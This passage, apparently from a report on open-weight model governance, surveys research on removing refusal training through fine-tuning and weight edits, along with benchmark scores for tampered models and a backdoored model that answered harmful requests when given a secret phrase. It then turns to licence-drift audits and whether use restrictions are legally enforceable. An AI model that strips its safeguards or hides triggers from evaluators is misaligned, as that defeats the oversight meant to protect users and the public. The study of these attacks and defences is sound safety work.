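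A company that fine-tunes a model with safeguards therefore has to test again whether the model refuses harmful requests. The results also make published derivatives harder to judge, because one that answers harmful requests may come from someone who wanted an uncensored model or from someone who wanted a better recipe assistant and never noticed the change.

### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training mostly changes whether the model answers a harmful request. The knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights, so an attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything about crime. The 2023 experiments fit this account. Yang and colleagues' models gave detailed answers on subjects that their hundred training examples never touched, so the content must have been there already. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack adjusted Llama 2's weights only five times, which led them to conclude that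 safety training makes fairly superficial changes.

In 2024 researchers found a more specific reason. As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers at each stage. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and features of the text, such as its language or mood, often correspond to particular directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that governed refusal.

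Suppressing activity in that direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused. When the researchers strengthened it instead, the models refused harmless requests, and a small Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The researchers could also make the suppression permanent by editing the weights, which required no further training or examples of harmful answers. They reported little effect on the models' other abilities.

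The edit's effect varied by model. On a set of 159 harmful requests, three edited Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba complied 78% to 84% of the time. The edited Llama 2 models complied only 4% to 23% of the time with Meta's default system prompt, but 61% to 80% without it. The prompt therefore preserved many refusals after the edit, although Arditi and colleagues doubted that its wording alone explained the difference. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can delete it.

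Later studies found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including some made on safety grounds and others made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. These had different directions, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work from 2025 in which Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal. It also covers a 2025 study in which Zhao and colleagues separated a signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusing, and found that a model could answer a request even while its internal activity marked the request as harmful. Small, targeted changes can still switch off most safety refusals without damaging much else.

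### TamperBench and newer models

By 2026 the many studies of tampering were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks, models and scoring. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, nearly all released after the 2023 experiments. Most were quite small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have had only the main training run, and others were finished chat models. Five were versions of a Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

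The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the kind that weakens safeguards by accident, six were fine-tuning on harmful data in different forms, and one interfered with the model's internal activity while it was running. They tried 40 variations of every attack on every model and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was, so a score of 0.85 reflects both how often the model gave harmful answers and their average quality.

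For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The hardened models did little better, except for one whose general abilities the hardening had already badly damaged. The most effective type of attack averaged 0.84 across the models, only slightly more than the 0.82 average for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data.

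Some of these models already had weak safeguards at release. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so its final 0.90 reflects those weak safeguards as much as the attack. Training after the main run had no consistent effect on scores. Finished Qwen3 models usually ended up with lower scores than their base versions, while finished Llama 3 models ended up with higher ones. The Llama difference seems to come from better writing, since both versions refused about equally often but the finished models gave fuller answers.

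Harmless fine-tuning raised the scores too, though by much less. The Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers kept the worst of 40 attempts and a company fine-tuning its own assistant wouldn't be looking for the worst result. Qi and colleagues' single run at recommended settings is a better guide to what an ordinary developer would see.

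When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability and pursued only the highest harm score, one Qwen3 model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but would have been of little use to a criminal. An attacker who wants a model that is both compliant and capable has to take some care to preserve its abilities, although nothing in the results suggests that this is difficult.

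Larger models were no better protected in the few cases tested. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion scored 0.86, both slightly above their 8-billion-parameter relatives. Hossain and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the largest open models are many times bigger. The experiments also tested only refusals. Attackers face a different problem with models that never learned a hazardous subject because the developer filtered the training data, and with newer methods meant to make refusals survive fine-tuning.

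The TamperBench scores and the 2023 percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show a trend. But TamperBench provides no evidence that three more years of safety training made refusals durable.

### Closed models lose their refusals too

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo more than those of Llama 2. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, without seeing its weights. They then fine-tuned both models on ten conversations that contained no toxic content but trained the models to be obedient. The share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reached 72.1% for Llama 2. Instructing the original GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey, without fine-tuning it, had not worked, although users have found many other prompts that get past the refusals of closed models.

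A provider can intervene where the publisher of an open model cannot, because it receives the customer's training data, carries out the fine-tuning and keeps the resulting model on its own machines. In 2023 OpenAI's controls at these points were weak. Its service accepted all 100 of the openly harmful examples, although GPT-4 classified every one as harmful when the researchers asked it to judge them. Neither GPT-4 nor any of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the ten obedient conversations.

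Qi and colleagues had more success when they added 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones, which cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. A provider could require every customer to include such examples. It could also test the finished model, but tests can miss harmful behavior. The researchers produced a version that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of the test requests, but to 63.3% when those requests included a secret phrase.

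The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and OpenAI could use them to tighten its service. Meta could not do the same for copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. As Hossain and colleagues point out, defences applied during or after fine-tuning only work if someone controls the process.

Offenders seem aware that the provider of a closed model has this control. The Internet Watch Foundation found dark-web forums that warn members against making abuse imagery with cloud services, and some that ban anyone who tries. Their stated reason is that a company might keep records and trace the user, not that its model might refuse. The foundation also criticises companies that have launched image tools without adequate safeguards, so it doesn't regard closed services as safe by default. But for people whose main concern is anonymity, a model on their own computer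 has an advantage that refusal training can't remove.

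## 2023 to 2026: what happens to licence terms when models are copied

A copied model keeps its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but its licence terms reach the next user only if the person sharing the model passes them on. In 2023 the research collaboration BigCode released a model for writing code under an OpenRAIL licence. Anyone who shared a modified version had to pass on the use restrictions, as is usual, and also supply a model card at least as good as the original, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). Researchers have since audited how often people comply with such terms. Licence terms often change or disappear as models are shared, which the researchers call licence drift, but the published rates depend heavily on what counts as a breach.

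### From models into applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from training datasets to models, and from models to applications. They collected the public records of 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face up to April 2025. To find applications, they took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched for their names in Python files on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code. A name can appear in a comment or in code that never runs, so they kept only files with a working command to load the model. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 code repositories, so the results on applications cover only a small, popular share of the 1.6 million models.

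A scanning program then searched each repository's licence and notice files, and the researchers sorted the hundreds of licences they found into categories. Among applications that used a model under a licence written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL or Llama, only 0.4% had an AI licence themselves. Applications kept non-commercial terms in 6.7% of cases, copyleft terms in 25.3% and permissive terms in 91.9%.

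These percentages only measure whether the model and the application fall into the same category. To estimate how many applications broke the model's terms, Jewitt and colleagues looked up each pair of licences in a licence compatibility table. They could classify both licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application, and the table showed a conflict for 128,568 of them (35.5%). A popular model counts once for every application that uses it, so this is a share of links, not of models or developers.

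| Model's licence | Application's licence | Conflicting links | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI licence | Permissive | 109,214 | 84.9% |
| Non-commercial | Permissive | 8,980 | 7.0% |
| Non-commercial, share-alike | Permissive | 3,338 | 2.6% |
| Permissive | Public domain | 2,117 | 1.6% |
| Copyleft | Permissive | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| All other pairs | | 3,217 | 2.5% |

Of all the links in the audit, conflicting or not, 30.1% move from an AI licence to a permissive one. So whether the audit shows mass disregard for ethical terms depends on whether that move is a breach.

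### Whether an MIT licence on the code breaks the model's terms

An application's own code and the model it uses can have different licences, so a developer can publish the code under MIT and tell users that the model comes with restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues accept this, having found that AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms "even if the application's own code is under a different license". In their table, they nevertheless count an AI licence followed by a permissive one as a conflict, so a developer who had passed on the terms could still be classed as a violator.

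The researchers also ran the links through two other compatibility tables. The European Commission's Licensing Assistant gave a conflict rate of 3.2%, and a table from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%. Excluding conflicts between AI and permissive licences, Jewitt and colleagues' own table gives 19,354 conflicts, or 5.3% of links, so that one rule accounts for most of the gap between their 35.5% and the Licensing Assistant's 3.2%. The lower rates don't show that developers comply, because tables designed for ordinary software have no rules about use restrictions and don't count dropped restrictions as conflicts.

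Many of these developers may not have owed anyone a copy of the terms. An application typically contains a line of code that names a model, and a software library downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs, so the GitHub repository contains no weights. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires people to supply the agreement when they distribute the model or a derivative, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), and someone who publishes only code has arguably distributed neither. The release for *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study that used Llama, Gemma and other models, is a careful example. It contains code and results but no weights, and its licence section lists each model's terms, with a note that anyone who distributes a derived model should check them. Running the finished application as a public service is different, at least under OpenRAIL, which counts an online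 service as distribution.

Some evidence suggests that few developers pass the terms on voluntarily. The scanning program could detect several licences in one repository, so it should have found any OpenRAIL licence copied alongside an MIT licence. Of the 513,561 licences it found, only 995 were AI licences. Even if each came from a different repository, fewer than 1% of the repositories had one. The scan may have missed some unusual licences, and it would not have detected cases where a developer only linked to the terms on a web page.

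A permissive licence is weak evidence of what a developer thinks of the model's terms. In a preliminary look at repositories that use closed models through a provider's service, Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% also had permissive licences. Those developers had no weights to relicense, so they had presumably put their usual licence on their own code. Many developers using open models probably did the same.

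*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) linked 12,180 GitHub repositories to 3,988 models and 708 datasets, and found at least one licence conflict in 52% of 68,778 supply chains. That figure depends heavily on how the paper defines a conflict. It counts one whenever something further down the chain permits more than the thing it depends on, and it treats any right that a licence doesn't mention as forbidden. Under this rule even MIT and Apache 2.0 conflict, although developers routinely combine them. The most common conflict between an application and a model, at 23.5%, was an application with no licence using a model under Apache 2.0. Applications with no licence using a model under Stable Diffusion's licence accounted for only 0.89%, so most of the conflicts behind the 52% figure have nothing to do with ethical provisions.

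None of these researchers examined what the applications do. The audits would record a student's drawing program and a deepfake service identically if both used Stable Diffusion and had an MIT licence. The deepfake service would break the model's terms even if it displayed them. The audits therefore can't show how much misuse occurs, or whether it is more common where the terms have disappeared. They do bear on Muñoz Ferrandis's expectation that use restrictions would become familiar as they passed from licence to licence, because people who never receive the restrictions can't learn them that way.

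### From one model to the next

The duty to pass on terms applies more clearly when someone makes a new model from an old one, because the new model usually contains the parent's weights, altered or not. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from uploaders' statements about parent models. One IBM model has 146 descendants across five generations.

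The licence changed in about 48,000 of 320,065 links between parent and child models, or 14.98%. The other 85% kept the parent's licence, a far better record than that of applications. But over 60% of the licences on the site are permissive, and a child that copies its parent's Apache label counts as keeping the licence. Changes tended to start from restrictive licences, so the rate among restricted parents alone is probably higher than 15%.

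Laufer and colleagues established this direction by comparing the 20 most common licences in pairs. They checked which way most of the changes went within each pair, then searched for the order of all 20 that fitted the most pairs. The best order fitted 132 of 140 pairs and 84% of individual changes. Gemma's licence came first, followed by two versions of the Llama licence and two OpenRAIL variants. Apache 2.0, the GPL and several Creative Commons licences came later.

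When models under Gemma's licence changed licence, they most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT. At the time of the study, Gemma's licence forbade pornographic uses and required distributors to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. Apache 2.0 and MIT don't forbid such uses, and they require people to pass on their own licence text, not Google's. Someone who downloaded such a derivative and trusted its label would not know that Google had forbidden any uses. These cases are better evidence of lost use restrictions than an MIT licence on an application's code, because the permissive label applies to the model itself.

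The order runs only roughly from strict to lenient. A change from MIT to Apache 2.0 also follows this order, so 84% is not the share of changes that removed restrictions. The general "openrail" label comes 16th, after both MIT and Apache 2.0, which suggests that changes between those licences and OpenRAIL more often added use restrictions than removed them. Some changes are also lawful, since OpenRAIL allows a derivative to have a different licence if that licence includes the restrictions.

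The family trees include only models whose uploaders recorded a parent. Someone who deliberately drops a licence has a good reason not to name the parent model, so the trees may omit the worst cases.

### Permissive licences lose their notices too

If developers dropped terms mainly because they objected to use restrictions, they should comply much better with permissive licences, which ask for little more than attribution. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested how well developers comply with these licences in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept only those they could trace back to a training dataset and forward to an application with at least one star on GitHub, which gave 124,278 chains.

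In 28,724 of these chains, the dataset, the model and the application all had a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). All three licences require people who redistribute the work to include the licence text and preserve copyright notices. The researchers checked whether each repository contained the licence text and whether it named a copyright holder.

| Type | Number | Full licence text | Text and copyright notice |
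|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, seven had both the licence text and the notice. The omission also makes compliance harder for downstream developers. The audit traced 907 applications to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences. The model has an Apache 2.0 label but no licence text, so the developers of those applications received no licence file to preserve.

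Even when a model had complete documents, developers rarely included them in their applications. The model's copyright notice appeared in 121 (5.75%) of the 2,104 links checked between such models and applications. The search looked for the exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed a paraphrase. As in the 2025 audit, an application that downloads the model when it runs may not be redistributing anything, so a missing notice doesn't prove that the developer broke the law.

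The figures are at least as consistent with carelessness as with the deceit implied by the team's term for the pattern, "permissive washing". A publisher who picks Apache 2.0 from a menu most likely does want people to use the model freely. The sample is also unusual, because the researchers could trace models from end to end only where developers had declared the training data, which they do for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), another audit with the same limitation, says that developers who disclose their data may comply with licences better or worse than those who don't.

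### Why the terms disappear

On GitHub, developers conventionally put a file named LICENSE in the main folder, and 94.0% of the permissively licensed applications in the 2026 audit had their licence information in such a file. On Hugging Face, the uploader enters a licence label at the top of the model card, and 95.8% of the models had licence information only there. Jewitt and colleagues think the design of Hugging Face explains much of the missing text. The site's design can't explain the later losses, because GitHub developers who documented their own licences still left out the notices of the models they used. Jewitt and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers treat a model like an ordinary software library and overlook its separate terms.

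Many developers also don't know what the terms are. In samples of licence discussions that Wang and colleagues read on both sites, questions about what a licence allows made up 21.1% of the discussions about models, compared with 3.6% for ordinary code. Half of the discussions about models were still open at the end of the study, whereas developers on GitHub had closed 61% of theirs within a day. A legal practitioner interviewed for *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024) recalled that even a very senior developer got parts of several licences wrong while confidently explaining them to colleagues.

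Even researchers can mistake one licence for another. *SAFT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, lists Gemma as an Apache 2.0 model and links to Google's code repository. *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that Google released Gemma 2's code under Apache 2.0 but the weights under its own terms, which probably explains the confusion. A developer who made the same mistake would drop the use restrictions unintentionally.

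Model cards also get shorter with each copy. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. This wording appeared on fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons) but not on merged or compressed models, so it probably comes from particular fine-tuning tools. A short card may still state the licence, and users may not read the card whatever its length. But warnings about unsuitable uses are usually in the card, and someone who accepts a tool's default text is unlikely to copy those warnings over.

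Laufer and colleagues explain the drift itself differently, suggesting that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Permissive licences are more convenient because they are familiar and let others reuse the work without asking a lawyer. The risk of ignoring an AI licence has also seemed small. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) advises developers to think of RAIL licences as a way to establish norms rather than as binding contracts. Whether courts would enforce them is a separate question.

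Copyleft licences offer a rough comparison because they also impose duties on later developers, though they have been in use for decades and enforced in some successful lawsuits. In the 2025 audit, they made up 6.3% of the licences in application repositories. Among applications built on copyleft models, 25.3% had a copyleft licence, while about three quarters had another kind. Familiarity or fear of a lawsuit may explain the higher share, but developers who already prefer copyleft may also be choosing copyleft models.

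No study has tested these explanations against one another, for example by changing the upload form on Hugging Face and measuring the effect. In the 2026 audit, developers also neglected licences that forbid almost nothing, so deliberate rejection of ethical terms looks like a minor cause. Relabelled Gemma models are harder to explain, since the uploader had to enter a new licence or let a tool do it. Confusion between the code and the weights could explain some of them, and a wish to remove the restrictions could explain others.

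### What licence-checking tools can repair

In 2025, Jewitt and colleagues also built LicenseRec, a tool that finds licences compatible with those of everything an application depends on and recommends the ones developers use most. It could suggest at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications and 78.0% of those between datasets and models. Most of the rest have no easy solution. Jewitt and colleagues say that if a model's training data came with a ban on commercial use, a new licence on the model cannot lift that ban, and a developer who wants to sell the application has to find another model.

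The 86.4% is the share of conflicts for which the tool had a recommendation, and it depends on the researchers' strict view of permissive licences. LicenseRec would recommend changing the code's licence for an MIT application that uses an OpenRAIL model, but by the researchers' own reading of AI licences, the developer would only need to keep the MIT licence and include the model's terms alongside it. The tool also relies on the labels that uploaders choose, so it cannot help with a Gemma derivative mislabelled as Apache 2.0.

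Wang and colleagues developed LiAgent, which uses a language model to read the licence text and list what it permits, forbids and requires. When the list contradicts itself, a second step rereads the licence and corrects the list. On 16 AI licences, LiAgent's best version scored 89% on a measure that penalises both missed terms and false alarms, compared with 81% for the leading earlier tool.

The team then reported 60 conflicts to the developers of popular, active projects, choosing cases that could be resolved by changing or clarifying the licence. Developers confirmed 11, rejected nine and had not answered the other 40 when the study appeared. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved MIT-licensed projects that used models under OpenRAIL or Llama 2 licences, and developers fixed four of those.

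Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0, adapted for models, that requires anyone who distributes a modified model to state the changes in an accompanying model card. Later users could then see which model a derivative came from and look up its terms, but only if the person who modified it had read the licence and written the card.

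## 2024 to 2026: whether use restrictions can be enforced in law

A developer may have little chance of winning in court against someone who breaks a use restriction or strips it from a derivative. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argue that, under American law, developers probably have no copyright in the weights they release, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. They add that federal copyright law may override some of those contracts. Some of this is settled law, and some is a prediction about how judges would apply existing rules to model weights.

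### Whether copyright covers model weights

Ordinary software licences, including the GPL, rely on copyright, so an author can sue people who copy a program without meeting the licence's conditions, even if they never agreed to the licence. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2008 that the conditions of an open-source licence can be enforced through copyright.

Henderson and Lemley think weights probably fall outside copyright, partly because copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produced solely from a person's prompt, because the machine determines how the prompt is carried out. Developers have similarly indirect control over training, since they choose the data and the method but software sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights are in effect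 the steps of a calculation.

One objection is that American courts have protected compiled programs since the 1980s, even though these are also long strings of numbers that no human can read. People who download a model copy its weights in full, just as a software pirate copies a whole program. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

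It is settled law that copyright requires a human author and excludes methods. Henderson and Lemley's application of these rules to weights is a prediction, and they cite no ruling on it. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons*, none of the main American statutes defines "model weights", so they do not directly settle the question. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, also places weights outside copyright and treats this as a deliberate policy. It argues that the law leaves functional knowledge unowned so that competitors can build on it, and that judges should not treat the lack of protection as an oversight to correct.

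Developers could try two other copyright claims. The first is that the weights embody their selection of training data. But American law protects a collection only if the selection is creative, and much of the selection is automated scraping of other people's work. Developers would also have to argue that a model contains its training data, which AI companies usually deny when authors sue them. The second claim is over the software that runs the model, which probably qualifies for copyright. However, this software is fairly simple, and users can load the same weights with a different program.

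Even if copyright did protect model weights, it might not support every clause in a licence. Courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from separate promises, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. A condition needs some connection to the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution. That connection is obvious for a duty to include the licence with every copy, but harder to see for a ban on using a model to give medical advice.

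### Who has agreed to the contract

Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence.

Contracts are easy to make online. American courts generally enforce terms that the user had to click to accept, but generally not terms that were merely posted somewhere on the site. Pages that say "by signing in, you accept our terms" fall in between. The official download pages for Llama and for Stability AI's image models now require explicit agreement, so people who download from them have probably made a contract. But Henderson and Lemley found a page run by Stability AI itself where anyone could use one of its models without seeing a link to any terms.

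The larger problem is that a contract binds only the people who made it. As the audits of licence drift show, many copies and derivatives circulate without the original terms, and someone who downloads one of those has no agreement with the developer. Courts have sometimes enforced terms that travel with a product and appear to each new user, as when a program displays its licence during installation, but a file of weights doesn't display a licence. The general rule is settled, but a developer could still ask a court to extend the exception to a model whose licence requires every distributor to pass on the terms. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be unsympathetic, since judges dislike restrictions imposed by someone who doesn't own the thing being restricted.

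### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a user who clicked "I agree" might not be bound by the terms. State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. Courts regularly apply it to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress left free for everyone. A contract claim usually survives if it depends on something substantially different from copying.

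Federal appeals courts disagree about how often copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so preemption almost never applies. Many other courts have followed it. The Second Circuit applied preemption more broadly in 2022, when it rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the songs, and the court found that its claim was really about copying.

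In 2024 William Alsup, a trial judge in California, relied on a different kind of preemption, which applies when a state-law claim obstructs the purposes of copyright law. The social media company X had sued Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts. Alsup ruled that X was using standard terms to build a "private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users. Other judges are free to reject this trial court decision.

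Henderson and Lemley predict that preemption will do the most damage to clauses that forbid training competing models. Use restrictions are more likely to survive because they have less to do with copying. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects privacy and reputation, and Alsup said that state privacy laws should survive preemption. Very specific restrictions might therefore be enforceable, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. But if other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning, even these could be preempted.

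OpenRAIL licences require anyone who distributes copies of a model to pass on its use restrictions. Distribution is one of the rights that copyright covers, so on Henderson and Lemley's reasoning this duty should be easier to challenge than the bans themselves. A court could hold that someone who accepted the licence must not use the model for harassment, yet refuse to enforce the clause meant to extend that ban to everyone else.

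### What a developer could win

Contract damages normally compensate for a loss. A developer that gives a model away will struggle to show that it lost money when a user used the model to harass a stranger. Henderson and Lemley say it is not obvious what remedies would be available. A court could order an identified user to stop or take down a copy, but other copies would remain.

Other laws do little more to help developers enforce use restrictions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works, but in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's safeguards, or fine-tuning them away, does not count as breaking such a lock. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against hacking, holding that people with lawful access to a computer system don't violate the law merely by misusing what they find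 there. Henderson and Lemley infer that removing a filter from a downloaded model isn't hacking, because the developer has already handed over the whole model. Some scholars think that removing built-in safeguards could count as unauthorised access, so the question remains open.

### A model republished under MIT

Suppose a laboratory releases a model under an OpenRAIL licence that forbids illegal uses. A hobbyist accepts the licence, then republishes the model under the MIT licence without the restrictions. A fraudster downloads the hobbyist's copy and uses it to write scam letters, and a pensioner loses her savings.

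The laboratory's best claim is against the hobbyist, who accepted the licence and then failed to pass on its terms. He could reply that copyright law overrides that duty. This argument would have a better chance in New York, where the Second Circuit's decisions apply, than in Chicago, where *ProCD* applies. If the laboratory won, it might get a court order to take down his copy, but it would have trouble proving a financial loss. If the download page had not asked him to accept anything, there might be no contract.

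The laboratory has no contract with the fraudster, who never saw its licence, so it would need a copyright in the weights to sue him. If a court recognised one, the fraudster's copy would be infringing, because the hobbyist could not give away rights he didn't have. A school that trusted the MIT label and used the model to help with homework would be infringing too. If the fraudster had accepted the licence himself, the laboratory could sue him for breach of contract, and the ban on illegal use would probably be among the easier terms to enforce.

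The hobbyist has no claim against the fraudster, since the MIT license allows any use. If the two had planned the republication together, the laboratory might have a further claim against the hobbyist for his part in the scheme.

The pensioner can sue the fraudster for fraud, and prosecutors can charge him. Neither has to rely on the licence or know which model he used.

### The enforcement record

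As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a use restriction. No such lawsuit has come to light since, although a small claim or a private settlement could easily go unnoticed. Developers have had many opportunities to sue, because the licences for Stable Diffusion and similar models almost always forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent, and many people have used the models to make them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images, but the suit relied on California's unfair competition law, not on the models' licences.

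A more recent dispute over data shows how much easier a case is when the two sides have dealt with each other directly. Fastcase, a legal publisher, licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi, which sells AI for legal research. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Fastcase later accused Alexi of using the data to train and run a competing commercial product. It ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, among other claims. Alexi denied any breach. Fastcase knew who had its data and what they had agreed to, which the publisher of an open-weight model often doesn't.

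Developers have made some formal demands outside court. In March 2023 Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub over unauthorised copies of its first Llama model, rather than over harmful use. Recipients began to contest the notices, the copies kept spreading, and Meta eventually gave up. Henderson and Lemley say they have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, though they don't name the companies. Providers of closed models can more simply ban a user's account, as OpenAI did in January 2024 to a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

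Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of lawsuits, since some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley think developers also have reason to fear the precedent. A developer that won a case over its own terms would strengthen the websites whose terms forbid AI training. By April 2026 there were 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026). Losing a case over Llama's licence could also hurt Meta, which uses terms of service to keep scrapers off its social networks, because the ruling could weaken those terms too.

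### How the terms can work without a lawsuit

A company may obey a restriction that it could probably defeat in court, because even a successful defence is expensive. Henderson and Lemley accept this, and cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep even an unenforceable contract. At a bank or a hospital, a clear ban may be enough to settle an internal argument about whether to try a prohibited use.

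The deterrent effect of unenforceable terms can also be harmful. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) studied 86 AI tools, all of which came with online terms. It concentrated on copyright, disputes and the provider's power to change the terms, and did not analyse use restrictions. It reports earlier findings that people may keep obeying unfair terms even after the law makes them void, and suggests penalties for companies that overuse such terms. Supporters of use restrictions therefore hope for the same deterrence that Newman and Sawicki want to prevent in other kinds of clause.

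Use restrictions can also deter useful research. The use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures and has no exception for good-faith research. A university team that wants to measure how easily the model's refusals can be removed has to worry that its work would breach the policy.

Gated downloads address one of the legal weaknesses by giving the developer a recorded agreement with each person who gets access this way. This greatly strengthens a claim against the hobbyist in the example, but not against people who download his copy.

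A takedown request can be cheaper than a lawsuit, and a host may prefer to remove a file rather than investigate who owns it. But a DMCA notice has to allege copyright infringement, so it has the same weakness as the licence if nobody owns the weights. Hosts may also risk less by ignoring a notice after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which narrowed companies' liability for infringement by their users, according to the copyright blog Copyhype (2026). A host can still remove a model under its own rules, whether or not copyright applies.

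### The position in Europe

Copyright in weights looks doubtful in the European Union too. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) cites a European ruling that expression dictated by technical function is not original, and lists several scholars who seem to reject copyright in models for similar reasons. But the EU also has a database right, dating from 1996, which protects substantial investment in a database even if the contents are unoriginal. The post describes this right, which has no equivalent in the United States, as a strong candidate for protecting weights.

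If the database right covers weights, the laboratory in the example could sue the fraudster in Europe without having a contract with him. It would first have to persuade a court that a table of weights is legally a database and that its spending on training is the right kind of investment. The American rule on preemption would also not block a contract governed by the law of an EU country. Developers therefore have a more promising but still untested argument in Europe.

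### Statutes or private terms

Henderson and Lemley want legislatures, not developers, to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. Statutes go through a political process and apply to everyone, including people who have never seen a licence. Companies write their terms alone and decide when to enforce them, and Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies would enforce bans on competition long before bans on abuse. Some use restrictions could also do harm if they became common. A blanket ban on medical diagnosis might keep a useful tool from patients. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers against relying on licence terms before a court has tested them. California has done this by requiring some developers to include a licence term about labelling AI-generated content.

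Supporters of use restrictions can reply, much as Contractor and colleagues did in 2020, that private terms fill a gap until suitable laws exist. Henderson and Lemley concede part of this. The US constitution prevents the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation, but a developer could forbid both in a contract. They would like courts to enforce some narrow restrictions of this kind but still refuse to enforce bans on competition. The case for private terms is weaker for fraud and child abuse imagery because these are already crimes. A licence adds only a possible claim by the developer, and no developer is known to have brought one.

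## 2024 to 2026: safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

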